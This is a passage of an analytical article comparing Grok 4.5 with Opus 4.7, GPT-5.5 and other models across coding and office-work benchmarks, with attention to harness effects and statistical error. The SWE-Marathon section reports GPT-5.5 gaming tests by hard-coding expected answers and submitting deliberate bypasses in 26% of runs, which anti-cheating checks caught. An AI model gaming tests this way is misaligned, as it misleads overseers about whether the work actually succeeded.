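| Fable 5 | 84.3% | 83.4% from OpenAI |

SpaceXAI used Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 but not for Opus 4.8. Using Anthropic's 82.7% for Opus 4.8 would reduce Grok 4.5's lead over that model from 4.4 points to 0.6. Using OpenAI's 88.0% for GPT-5.5 would put Grok 4.5 almost 5 points behind GPT-5.5 instead of tied with it.

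Grok 4.5's score also depends on the harness. A later copy of the leaderboard published by Snorkel AI lists it at 79.3% (±2.9 points) in Cursor's command-line agent. That is 4 points lower than in Grok Build, about level with Opus 4.8 and 4 points behind GPT-5.5. It is still well above any plausible figure for Opus 4.7, so this is Grok 4.5's safest lead over that model among the developer-reported results.

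The test can barely distinguish the best models anymore. Its harder successor, Terminal-Bench 3.0, has 74 tasks, and Terminal-Bench lists Grok 4.5 at 17.8% on it and Opus 4.8 at 21.1%. With so few tasks, that gap could easily be due to chance.

### SWE-Marathon

SWE-Marathon measures whether an agent can finish a whole project. Its 20 tasks include writing a C compiler, rewriting the cluster-management system Kubernetes in a different programming language, and building a working copy of Slack. The agent has 2 to 10 hours for each task, which *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates would take an expert 40 to 400 hours.

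Most tasks include some visible tests the agent can use as it works, but hidden checks decide the result. These checks may compare the new program's output with the original's, measure its speed or look for signs of cheating. For three of the copied products, another AI agent also opens the finished application in a browser and tries to use it. In one run, a copy of Slack passed all its technical tests but failed because users couldn't get past the registration window.

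Grading is close to all-or-nothing. In one attempt at the C compiler, Opus 4.7 submitted work that passed 778 of 780 visible tests and got no credit. GPT-5.5, attempting the same task, gave up on some language features and instead wrote code that produced the expected answers to the visible tests. An anti-cheating check caught this and set the score to zero.

Desai and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 submitted work containing a deliberate bypass in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.7. None of the bypasses they identified, from any model, earned credit. GPT-5.5's 12% score therefore partly reflects how often it cheated, and it might have scored higher if it had kept working on those tasks.

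In a footnote, SpaceXAI gives the benchmark's website as the source of the tasks, but it doesn't say who ran the models. Desai and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, so those two scores probably come from them. They published their paper in June, before Grok 4.5's release, and tested no Grok model. SpaceXAI most likely ran Grok 4.5 itself, since it names outside testers for several other benchmarks in the card.

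The 13-point lead over Opus 4.7 is large, but 20 tasks are very few. Desai and colleagues ran each model five times on every task, which makes 100 attempts. If SpaceXAI did the same and all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{100} + \frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{100}} \approx 0.058$$

and the lead would be 2.2 standard errors, enough to make chance unlikely. But five attempts at the same compiler tell less about a model than attempts at five different projects. In the extreme case, where a model always passes or always fails a given task, the repeats add no information. Replacing 100 with 20 in the formula gives a standard error of 13 points, as large as the lead itself. The truth lies somewhere between these cases, so the result favors Grok 4.5 over Opus 4.7 without settling the matter.

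SpaceXAI also wrote, correctly, that Grok 4.5 beat "all other frontier models tested", but the model's 3-point lead over Opus 4.8 is too small to rule out chance, even if all 100 attempts were independent.

The models rank differently on SWE-Marathon-Ext, a related test that Mercor (2026) built from 12 tasks modeled on business software such as Calendly, Figma and Shopify. GPT-5.5 scored 73%, Grok 4.5 67% and Opus 4.8 65%. Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 are again close together, but GPT-5.5, which was last in SpaceXAI's chart, is second here, narrowly behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Its poor result on the original test may reflect those 20 tasks, and its tendency to cheat on them, more than its ability to complete long projects.

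### ProgramBench and CyberGym

In ProgramBench, the agent gets a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read, and its documentation. The agent must write new source code that behaves the same way. It has no internet access and may not use a decompiler, a tool that turns compiled programs back into readable code.

SpaceXAI reports the share of behavioral tests that the rebuilt programs pass, because no model it lists can fully rebuild more than 0.5% of the programs. Grok 4.5's versions, though mostly incomplete, passed 57.2% of the tests. GPT-5.5 scored 3 points higher.

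Opus 4.8 scored 57.1%, almost the same as Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI first labeled that result "max", then relabeled it "xhigh" without changing the score. If the new label is right, Opus 4.8 wasn't run at its highest effort setting, where it might have scored higher. SpaceXAI doesn't say who ran the models.

CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce known security flaws in software, for example by triggering the crash that a flaw allows. SpaceXAI switched off Grok 4.5's usual safeguards for this test to measure the model's ability rather than its willingness to help. The 0.0% that SpaceXAI first recorded for Opus 4.8 was therefore not a fair comparison, because Opus 4.8 had refused every task.

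The revised card uses the developers' own figures, including 78.1% for Opus 4.8. On those figures, Grok 4.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 7.3 points and GPT-5.5 by 6.7. But each developer tested its own model with its own setup, and differences in setup can change scores by as much as these leads. For example, GPT-5.5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 range from 78.2% in the Terminus 2 harness to the 88.0% that OpenAI reported.

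## Coding tests run by outside evaluators

Even when an outside evaluator runs every model itself, its choice of harness can determine the result. On the same 113 coding tasks, Grok 4.5 scores 22 points higher than Opus 4.7 with one harness and about the same with another.

### DeepSWE

Those 113 tasks make up DeepSWE, a benchmark from the data company Datacurve. Datacurve wrote new problems for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages and never submitted the solutions to those projects, according to Epoch AI. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen an answer in training, and it can't look one up as agents did on SWE-Bench Pro. Hand-written checks test what the finished program does, so a solution can pass even if it looks nothing like Datacurve's.

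When DeepSWE launched in May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that the test separated models that had scored close together on SWE-Bench Pro. Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by almost 6 points in the developers' SWE-Bench Pro figures but trailed it by 16 points on DeepSWE.

In the results SpaceXAI reported, Grok 4.5 scored 9 points lower on version 1.1 of *DeepSWE* than on version 1.0. The drop could come from the new version, the new harness or the change of tester, since Artificial Analysis ran version 1.0 and Datacurve ran version 1.1. However, Datacurve's own leaderboard for version 1.0 also used the mini-swe-agent harness, which makes it possible to separate these effects for the other models.

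| Model | 1.0, maker's harness | 1.0, mini-swe-agent | 1.1, mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | Not listed | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 70% | 67% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 58% | 59% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.1% | 54% | Not listed |

The change of version had little effect. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) explains that the company kept the same problems but changed the grading. It now tests the changes an agent has committed (saved in Git) in a fresh environment, where the agent can't have tampered with the testing software. Datacurve also removed unreliable tests from some tasks and fixed outside software that had changed since it wrote the tasks.

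Datacurve ran ten combinations of model and effort setting on both versions of the test. Eight scores changed by less than 4 points, and none fell by more than 3.8. If the new version affected Grok 4.5's score similarly, it accounts for less than half of the model's 9-point drop, and the rest comes from the harness or other differences between the two testers' setups.

Version 1.1's change to grading only committed work could still have hurt Grok 4.5 in particular. A model that often doesn't commit its work would lose credit for finished solutions. Datacurve publishes the records of its runs, which should show whether this happened.

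Opus 4.7 has no score on Datacurve's June leaderboard for version 1.1. The best substitute is its 54% on version 1.0. If the new version changed that score by no more than 4 points, Opus 4.7 would score between 50% and 58%. Grok 4.5's 53% is within that range, so the two models would be about level in a shared harness.

The 22-point lead in SpaceXAI's chart comes more from Opus 4.7's poor result in Claude Code than from Grok 4.5's good result in Grok Build. Opus 4.7 scored 14 points higher in mini-swe-agent than in Claude Code. Artificial Analysis found a similar gap in its own runs at medium effort, where Opus 4.7 resolved 40% of DeepSWE 1.0 in the open-source harness OpenCode (*Grok Build vs. Opencode*) but only 27% in Claude Code (*Claude CodeとGrok Build*, in Japanese). The reason is unclear, but the problem seems specific to Opus 4.7, because Opus 4.8 scored about the same in Claude Code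 and mini-swe-agent.

GPT-5.5 leads Grok 4.5 by 2 points when each model runs in its maker's harness and by 14 points when both run in mini-swe-agent. If each score came from a single attempt at 113 tasks, the gap would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the 2-point lead could easily be due to chance, while the 14-point lead is probably real.

### Which harness is fairer

A shared harness prevents a company from raising its score by improving the software around the model. The SWE-bench and mini-swe-agent team also says it does not tune the setup to raise scores. The result is therefore a better measure of the model itself, at least when it works with simple tools.

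The usual objection to testing models with only a command line is that customers don't work this way. A developer who pays for Grok 4.5 can run it in Grok Build, which has tools the model can use well, so a test without those tools may miss much of what the model can do. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that OpenAI's models scored between 4 and 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, a harness with only a command line.

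That reply is right about products, but a company's own harness doesn't always get the best from its model. On DeepSWE, both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did better in mini-swe-agent than in their makers' harnesses. Alibaba's Qwen team later tried a newer model in both Claude Code and mini-swe-agent and reported the higher score, which came from mini-swe-agent, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*.

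Many customers also use Grok 4.5 outside Grok Build, for example in Cursor or GitHub Copilot. The 22-point lead is the relevant figure for someone choosing between Grok Build and Claude Code. But Musk compared models, so the results from the shared harness are a closer test of his claim. Those results were nearly tied, which fits "roughly comparable" better than a 22-point win does.

Testing each model in several harnesses would be better than either approach. Datacurve's testing tool can already run Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, according to the dataset's page on Harbor, but the page doesn't list Grok Build.

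### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index averages three benchmarks with equal weight. In July 2026 these were DeepSWE 1.0, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of answering questions about code. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 in Grok Build scored 76 on the index and ranked third, on par with GPT-5.5 in Codex and just below Fable 5 in Claude Code.

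By August Grok 4.5's score had fallen to 64, almost entirely because Artificial Analysis changed how it grades SWE-Atlas-QnA. This benchmark, from Scale AI, has 124 questions that require an agent to trace how a project's code works and explain it. A language model grades each answer against about ten criteria. According to the firm's *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, answers earned partial credit until July 2026, when it began requiring answers to meet every criterion.

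SpaceXAI's card lists Grok 4.5 at 84% on this test and GPT-5.5 at 81%, which are almost certainly partial-credit scores. Under the stricter rule Grok 4.5 scored 48% and GPT-5.5 36%. A large drop is what one would expect. If a model met each of ten criteria with a probability of 84%, independently of the others, it would give a complete answer only

$$0.84^{10} \approx 0.17$$

or 17% of the time. Grok 4.5 did much better than that, so its mistakes probably cluster, with several in some answers and none in others.

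Grok 4.5's score fell 36 points on one of the index's three equally weighted tests, which accounts for its whole 12-point fall on the index, from 76 to 64. GPT-5.5 lost 45 points on the same test, or 15 on the index, so the tie in July became a 3-point lead on the index for Grok 4.5. Partial credit counts answers that are mostly right, while the stricter rule requires answers a programmer could rely on without checking. Grok 4.5 leads on the test under both rules, but its 12-point lead under the stricter rule is only about two standard errors, and its 3-point lead under partial credit could easily be due to chance.

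The table shows the August version of the index, which also used Terminal-Bench 2.1. The GPT-5.5 scores come from Artificial Analysis' *CodexとGrok Build*, and the others from the matching page for Claude Code.

| Model and harness | Index | DeepSWE 1.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (high), Grok Build | 64 | 60% | 84% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 (max), Claude Code | 62 | 56% | 84% | 47% |
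| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), Codex | 61 | 64% | 83% | 36% |
| Opus 4.7 (max), Claude Code | 52 | 40% | 78% | 37% |

Grok 4.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 12 points. More than half of that lead comes from DeepSWE, where running in Claude Code seems to have lowered Opus 4.7's score. At medium effort, Opus 4.7 scored 50 on the July version of the index in OpenCode, 8 points more than in Claude Code. Raising effort from medium to max added 10 points in Claude Code. The same gain in OpenCode would bring Opus 4.7 to about 60, 4 points behind Grok 4.5. Nobody seems to have published a max-effort run in OpenCode, and extra effort may help less when the starting score is higher.

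On Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis measured 78% for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, which supports the 78.9% in SpaceXAI's own chart that had looked like a copying mistake. Using that score, Grok 4.5 leads Opus 4.7 by about 6 points instead of 13. With 89 tasks, 6 points is roughly one standard error, so the lead is much less secure than it looked.

These scores can't be compared with the current index because Artificial Analysis has since replaced DeepSWE and moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench. Its *Claude Code vs. Grok Build* lists the newer Grok 4.7 at 42, but that doesn't mean Grok 4.7 is worse at coding than Grok 4.5, which scored 64 on the earlier index.

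### APEX-SWE

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write and grade tasks for AI models, built the APEX-SWE benchmark with the coding company Cognition. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs* describes two kinds of tasks. In integration tasks, the agent builds and deploys a system that connects several services. In observability tasks, it works out why a system is failing, using logs and measurements like those engineers have for live software. A language model grades each attempt against criteria written by software engineers, and the attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

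In March, Hiremath, Kottamasu and colleagues (2026) reported a best score of 41.5% on these tasks. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) listed Opus 4.7 at 41.3% and GPT-5.5 at 40.8%. Grok 4.5 later scored 51.2%, second only to Fable 5, according to Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX*.

Mercor gives margins of error of 6.0 points for Grok 4.5 and 6.3 for Opus 4.7. Assuming that these are 95% ranges and that the results are independent, the margin for the gap between the two models is

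$$\sqrt{6.0^2 + 6.3^2} \approx 8.7$$

points. Grok 4.5's lead is 9.9, slightly more than chance would usually produce. Its 10.4-point lead over GPT-5.5 also just exceeds the margin, which is 8.8 points in that case. This is the best outside evidence that Grok 4.5 is better than Opus 4.7 at some kinds of coding, and it doesn't depend on the DeepSWE runs in Claude Code.

The Opus 4.7 score is a month older than Grok 4.5's, though, and Mercor's results can change over time. Mercor's June post gave Fable 5 a score of 65.5%, which SpaceXAI first published and later replaced with 54.8%. The higher figure was therefore an earlier Mercor result, not an error by SpaceXAI. Mercor ran that test before Fable 5's release, and the public version may have behaved differently. Opus 4.8's score changed by only 2 points between Mercor's June post and SpaceXAI's revised card.

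Grok 4.5 ranks high mainly because it scored 65.0% on integration tasks, the highest Mercor had recorded for any model. It scored 37.3% on observability. Mercor's *Best AI models for coding & software engineering work* gives GPT-5.5 52.7% on integration, which implies about 29% on observability because the overall score is the average of the two halves. Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% on observability, 6 points above Grok 4.5. Someone who mostly needs help diagnosing failures would therefore have less reason to choose Grok 4.5 than its overall score suggests.

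Mercor also tested whether models do as well on new tasks as on familiar ones. It added private tasks to SWE-bench Verified, an older public set of bug-fixing tasks. Grok 4.5 fell from 81.7% on the public tasks to 70.7% on the private ones, while Opus 4.8 fell from 88.5% to 63.3%. The new tasks may be harder, but that wouldn't explain why Opus 4.8 lost more than twice as many points. The result is evidence against Grok 4.5's coding scores depending unusually heavily on tasks it had seen in training, a possible concern after the CursorBench leak.

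### FrontierSWE

FrontierSWE, from the company Proximal, gives an agent up to 20 hours per task. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists examples from the version released in September, such as rewriting Git in the programming language Zig and training a weather-forecasting model. Few agents finish such work completely, so the benchmark gives partial credit.

In July, Proximal ranked models by "dominance". Grok 4.5 had 78%, behind Fable 5 at 89% and ahead of Opus 4.8 at 73% and GPT-5.5 at 70%. SpaceXAI's card defines dominance as a win rate against a "random baseline". That term is ambiguous, but an earlier set of scores in CodeSOTA's *FrontierSWE* makes it much more likely that the baseline is a randomly chosen rival from the same list. The 11 models there average 50%, as they would under that definition.

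On this reading, if *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of tasks on which model *i* beats model *j*, with ties counted as half, the dominance of model *i* among *N* models is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}$$

Every win for one model is a loss for another, so the average has to be 50%. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Grok 4.5's 78% means it usually did better than a typical rival on the list, not that it completed 78% of the work or beat GPT-5.5 on 78% of the tasks.

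A model's dominance can fall even if its own results don't change, because a strong new model adds another opponent that can beat it. In CodeSOTA's list, which doesn't include Grok 4.5 or Fable 5, Opus 4.8 had 83%, GPT-5.5 79% and Opus 4.7 69%. By July, Opus 4.8 had fallen 10 points and GPT-5.5 had fallen 9.

SpaceXAI's chart has no score for Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.7's older score of 69% can't be compared directly with Grok 4.5's 78%. If Opus 4.7's score fell about as much as the other two did, it would have been roughly 60% in July, 18 points below Grok 4.5. That is only an estimate, and CodeSOTA is a secondary source. But Opus 4.7 trailed GPT-5.5 by 10 points in the earlier results, and Grok 4.5 later beat GPT-5.5 by 8. Grok 4.5 ran in SpaceXAI's own command-line harness, which may again account for part of its lead.

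Grok 4.5 ranked first in research tasks and second in both implementing software and improving software performance, according to xAI's X post *Grok 4.5 at #2 on Proximal's FrontierSWE benchmark*.

### Tests by individual developers

Fabio Akita, a programmer who blogs about software development, asks every model to build the same chat application, similar to ChatGPT, using the web framework Ruby on Rails, and to write tests for it. He reads the code himself and scores the project from 0 to 100 on eight criteria. A second judge scores it without knowing which model wrote it.

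In AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks*, Opus 4.7 came first with 97 points. Grok 4.5 scored 87, which put it in the highest of Akita's four tiers, and GPT-5.5 scored 85. This is one of the few comparisons in which Opus 4.7 clearly beats Grok 4.5.

Akita's review found a bug in Grok 4.5's application that the tests Grok 4.5 wrote had missed. When a user sends a message, the program saves it to the conversation, then sends the language model the whole saved conversation followed by the new message. The language model therefore receives each new message twice. The tests all pass because they start from a conversation without the new message, a situation that never occurs in real use. A benchmark with automatic checks would catch this bug only if it included a test for it.

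GPT-5.5's score shows how uncertain such ratings are. Akita first gave it 96 points. While comparing GPT-5.5's project with one by GPT-5.6 Sol, the second judge pointed out problems that the first review had missed, and Akita confirmed them. GPT-5.5 had packaged the application with development settings and full administrator rights, and had written no tests of how it handles failures. Akita cut the score to 85, which moved GPT-5.5 from 9 points ahead of Grok 4.5 to 2 points behind.

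The correction was larger than the 10-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.5. Akita wrote that the earlier reviews in general had paid too little attention to packaging, but reported new scores only for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Opus 4.7's score of 97 comes from one of those earlier reviews and might also fall if Akita reviewed it again.

Even with perfect grading, Akita's test would cover only one assignment in one framework. A second attempt by Grok 4.5 might not contain the duplicated message, or might contain a worse mistake. A test like this is useful for finding the kinds of mistakes a model makes and for separating working applications from broken ones, as when Grok 4.20, an older model, scored 25, but it can't reliably rank models that are 10 points apart.

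GitHub reported "strong results" for Grok 4.5 on terminal-based coding tasks in its internal testing. That agrees with the model's Terminal-Bench scores, but GitHub published no figures and no comparison with Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. It was also announcing that Copilot customers could now use the model, so its report adds very little to the evidence for Musk's claim.

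## Tests of office and professional work

SpaceXAI also promotes Grok 4.5 for office work and made it the default model in its add-ins for Microsoft Word, PowerPoint and Excel. This part of Musk's claim has the least direct evidence, because neither version of the model card includes an Opus 4.7 score on an office test. The cards list scores for Grok 4.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the first two tests below, and results for the other two come from outside sources. Opus 4.7 has a published result only on an older version of the first test.

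| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo score) | 1535 | 1600 | 1493 |
| τ³-Banking | 32.6% | 27.6% | 31.3% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 51.4% | 48.5% | 42.1% |
| APEX-Agents (pass@1) | 34.2% | Not stated | 38.5% |

Outside evaluators ran all four tests.

### GDPval-AA v2

OpenAI built the GDPval dataset from the work of 44 occupations in nine major industries. The public part has 220 tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, and each requires a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides.

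In an example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the model acts as a touring band's sound technician and has to draw a one-page stage plan for the crew at each venue. The brief has many details that are easy to miss. The drummer sings but doesn't use in-ear monitors, so the plan needs a loudspeaker on the floor at about the drummer's ten o'clock. The bass player also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, and each needs its own connection box. A script could check that the model produced a PDF, but not whether a crew could set up the stage from it.

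Artificial Analysis therefore grades models by comparing their work. Every model works in Stirrup, the firm's open-source harness, where it can run commands and browse the web. A judge then compares two models' files for the same task, without being told which model made which, and picks the better submission. For version 2, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a rotating panel of leading AI models as judges, raised the limit on a model's turns from 100 to 250, and set the level of human professionals at 1000 points.

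The results of these comparisons produce an Elo score for each model. If models A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Only the difference between the ratings matters. For a 50-point lead, the formula gives

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-50/400}} \approx 0.57$$

or 57%, so the lower-rated model should still win 43 comparisons out of 100.

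Grok 4.5 leads GPT-5.5 by 42 points in SpaceXAI's revised card, 1535 to 1493, and should win 56% of their comparisons. The original 14 July card listed them at 1539 and 1494, and Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.5 a rating of 1543 at launch. Opus 4.8 leads Grok 4.5 by 65 points and should win 59% of their comparisons.

The small changes in Grok 4.5's rating probably don't reflect any change in its work. Like dominance on FrontierSWE, an Elo score depends on the other models in the pool, and new models kept joining. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 38 points between June and the revised card, so the gap between them stayed the same. A later comparison page, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, lists Grok 4.5 at 1430. Comparing that number with GPT-5.5's 1493 from July would wrongly suggest that GPT-5.5 was ahead.

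SpaceXAI's cards include no confidence intervals. On the leaderboard for version 2.1, the intervals for the top models extend 18 to 27 points either side of the rating. If the July ratings were about as precise, the margin of error for the gap between two models would be 25 to 38 points. Grok 4.5's 42-point lead over GPT-5.5 is just above that range, so it is probably real, though small. The ratings are based on a single attempt at each of 220 tasks.

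Opus 4.7 can only be compared indirectly, through its rating on the first version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it at 1753 in April. Artificial Analysis later listed GPT-5.5 at 1777, and in May it rated Opus 4.8 at 1890 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These ratings can't be compared directly with those from version 2, because the scale, the judges and the turn limit all changed. The gaps between models may carry over better, since Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 113 points on the old version and by 107 on the new one.

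If the other gaps carried over too, Opus 4.7 would be rated 1469 based on its 24-point gap below GPT-5.5, or 1463 based on its 137-point gap below Opus 4.8. Either rating is roughly 70 points behind Grok 4.5, which would then win about 60% of their comparisons. The estimate is rough because it combines four ratings. If each has a margin of error of 25 points, the result has one of about 50, before allowing for the new judges. Still, the estimate makes a large lead for Opus 4.7 on this kind of work unlikely, and it fits well with parity or a modest Grok 4.5 lead.

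The comparison with human professionals needs more caution. Grok 4.5 is 535 points above the level set for them, so by the rating formula its work should win 96% of comparisons with theirs. But the judges are AI models, which may give too much credit for polish or miss an error that would embarrass someone in front of a client. If the judges share these tendencies, they would raise every model's rating relative to the humans but affect the comparison between Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 much less.

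### τ³-Banking

τ³-Banking tests customer support at a financial company. The agent talks with a simulated customer, looks up the bank's rules and uses tools that change the bank's records. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* describes the rules as part of a large, unstructured knowledge base, so finding the right one is a big part of the job. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state, which requires no subjective judgment.

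Suppose a customer reports a stolen card and wants a new one sent to a new address. The rules might require the agent to confirm the customer's identity, block the old card and delay the address change until a second check. An agent that explains all of this correctly but never blocks the card fails. An agent that completes every step correctly but then refunds a fee against the rules also fails, because the database now has an entry that shouldn't be there.

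Artificial Analysis reported at launch that Grok 4.5 had the top score, 33% against 31% for GPT-5.5. With decimals, the lead is 1.3 points. The published results don't come with a number of tasks, but the earlier formula can be turned around to ask how many it would take for such a lead to stand out from chance:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times \sqrt{0.326 \times 0.674 + 0.313 \times 0.687}}{0.013}\right)^2 \approx 9{,}900$$

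That is more than 13 times the size of the public SWE-Bench Pro set, so Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 are almost certainly tied. Confirming even the 5-point lead over Opus 4.8 would take about 650 independent attempts per model. By the time of the revised card, GPT-5.6 Sol had passed Grok 4.5 by 0.4 points, a gap no more meaningful than the one between Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5.

The low scores matter more to a bank than the models' ranking. The best models in July failed about two thirds of the tasks, so a bank could not let any of them handle customers' accounts unsupervised.

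Some of those failures may have been grading errors. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a newer version of the test that fixes errors in grading runs where the agent hit a problem and then recovered. Most models' scores on the firm's overall index changed by less than a point, but the banking test made up only 14% of that index, so a model could gain 7 points on the test and still gain less than one on the index. The correction could easily have been larger than the gap between Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The top models on the current leaderboard score about 51%, which reflects some mixture of better models and better grading.

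### AutomationBench-AA

Zapier, a company that connects business software, wrote AutomationBench to test whether agents can do routine office work without breaking company rules. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes 657 private tasks in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. The agent works in simulated versions of 40 programs, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and must work out which commands each program accepts. Some of the records it finds are irrelevant, and a few are misleading.

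Zapier wrote nearly 12,000 checks for these tasks, and each is either an objective or a guardrail. An objective is something the agent has to make true, and a guardrail is something already true when the agent starts that has to stay true.

For example, a manager might ask an agent to send renewal offers to the 20 customers whose contracts end this month, but the customer database has a note not to contact one of them because of a legal dispute. The emails to the other 19 are objectives, and the guardrail is that the customer in the dispute receives nothing. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a single violation reduces the task's score to zero, even if the other 19 emails were perfect. Without a violation, the agent gets credit for the share of objectives it completed.

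In Artificial Analysis' first results, published two days before Grok 4.5 came out, Opus 4.8 scored 48.5% with 0.55 violations per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 42.1% with 0.66. The Grok 4.5 figures that circulated at launch, 51.4% and 0.63 violations, come from Handy AI's newsletter. Artificial Analysis' comparison with Sonnet 5 and its *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)* also put Grok 4.5 above both of those scores, but at 58%, and neither gives a violation rate. The firm probably reran the model or adjusted the test after July, so the 51.4% is safer to compare with the July scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

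With 657 tasks, the standard error is at most about 2 points for each score and 2.8 points for the difference between two scores. Partial credit can only reduce these errors. Grok 4.5's 2.9-point lead over Opus 4.8 could well be due to chance, but its 9.3-point lead over GPT-5.5 is too large to be. The launch results don't include Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.7 is no better at these tasks than its successor, Grok 4.5 at least matches it.

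Grok 4.5 broke more rules than Opus 4.8 but still scored higher. This is possible because the violation rate is an average over all tasks, and a model can break several guardrails in one run, which the score counts as a single zero. Grok 4.5's violations may have been concentrated in fewer tasks, or it may have finished more of the work in tasks where it broke no rules. A company can't tell which from the score, and the difference matters if the mistakes involve payroll or customers' data.

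Handy AI warned against using Grok 4.5 near live financial or customer systems, saying it had the highest violation rate "in its comparison set". Grok 4.5 did have a higher rate than Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.5's was slightly higher still. The warning is sensible, but it applies to every model in the July results, since even the model with the lowest rate, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 0.46 violations per task.

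### APEX-Agents

GPT-5.5 scored higher than Grok 4.5 on APEX-Agents, which Mercor built from long assignments in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. GPT-5.5 completed 38.5% of the 480 tasks on the first attempt, while Grok 4.5 completed 34.2% and ranked seventh on Mercor's list. The standard error of that gap is about 3.1 points, so the 4.3-point lead is at most weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at these tasks.

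The direction of the result is still interesting because Grok 4.5 beat GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA. Grading may explain the difference. A GDPval-AA judge compares two reports and has to prefer one, so the better report earns points even if neither is fit to send. In APEX-Agents, as in APEX-SWE, a task passes only if the work meets every criterion.

Mercor also publishes a mean score with partial credit. For Grok 4.5 that score is 50.9%, almost 17 points above its pass rate. A legal memo that meets four of five criteria adds 80% to the mean and nothing to pass@1. The two numbers together also show how close the failed attempts came. If a model passes a share *p* of the tasks and has a mean score of *m*, its average score on the tasks it failed is

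$$f = \frac{m - p}{1 - p}$$

because every passed task contributes a full score to the mean.

| Field | Pass@1 | Mean score | Average on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 37.3% | 44.2% | 11% |
| Corporate law | 25.4% | 52.2% | 36% |
| Management consulting | 39.9% | 56.2% | 27% |

Grok 4.5 met 52.2% of the criteria on the law tasks on average, but that figure includes the quarter of tasks on which it did everything right. On the rest it averaged only 36%. Some of those attempts surely came close, but a typical failure left most of the work undone or wrong. Mercor's conclusion that the model already completes most of each legal task and "gets close and doesn't finish" is therefore too generous.

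The banking failures were worse, at 11%. Grok 4.5 tended to get banking tasks either entirely right or almost entirely wrong, possibly because they often depend on a financial model in which one wrong input spoils every figure after it. A result that is wrong throughout may be easier for a user to spot than a memo with a single bad clause.

Mercor's post doesn't give a score for Opus 4.7, and it compares Opus 4.8 with other models only by field. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol matched Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with 60.2% in law and 59.5% in consulting. These must be mean scores, since Sol's overall pass rate was only 37.7%. By mean score, Grok 4.5 trailed Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by about 8 points in law and 3 in consulting. It trailed Opus 4.8 by about 6 points in investment banking. Mercor's test is the only office test here on which Grok 4.5 trails both models, and it has the most demanding assignments.

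Grok 4.5 had its lowest pass rate in law. This seems to conflict with SpaceXAI's claim, made without giving a score, that the model ranked first on a legal benchmark, though the two tests may measure different legal work.

A first-attempt pass rate also doesn't show how consistent a model is. When Mercor gave GPT-5.5 four attempts at each task, the model solved 45.8% of the tasks at least once but only 30.8% all four times. The lower figure matters most to someone who assigns a task once and can't check the result, but Mercor didn't publish that figure for Grok 4.5.

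### AA-Briefcase and Harvey LAB-AA

When Grok 4.5 came out, Artificial Analysis hadn't yet run it on AA-Briefcase, the firm's test of long office projects. The test has four simulated projects, each several weeks long, with thousands of files in total. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the 91 tasks cover fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. The agent may have to find a requirement that appears only in an old chat message or a spreadsheet, then write a memo or presentation that takes it into account. Judges check each piece of work against a list of criteria and compare its analytical depth and presentation with those of another model's work. The firm combines the results for criteria, analysis and presentation into one Elo score.

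Grok 4.5 now scores 1278 on this test. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000, so Grok 4.5 is 278 points ahead of that version. By the Elo formula, this lead would mean a win rate of 83%, though the formula fits a combined score only loosely.

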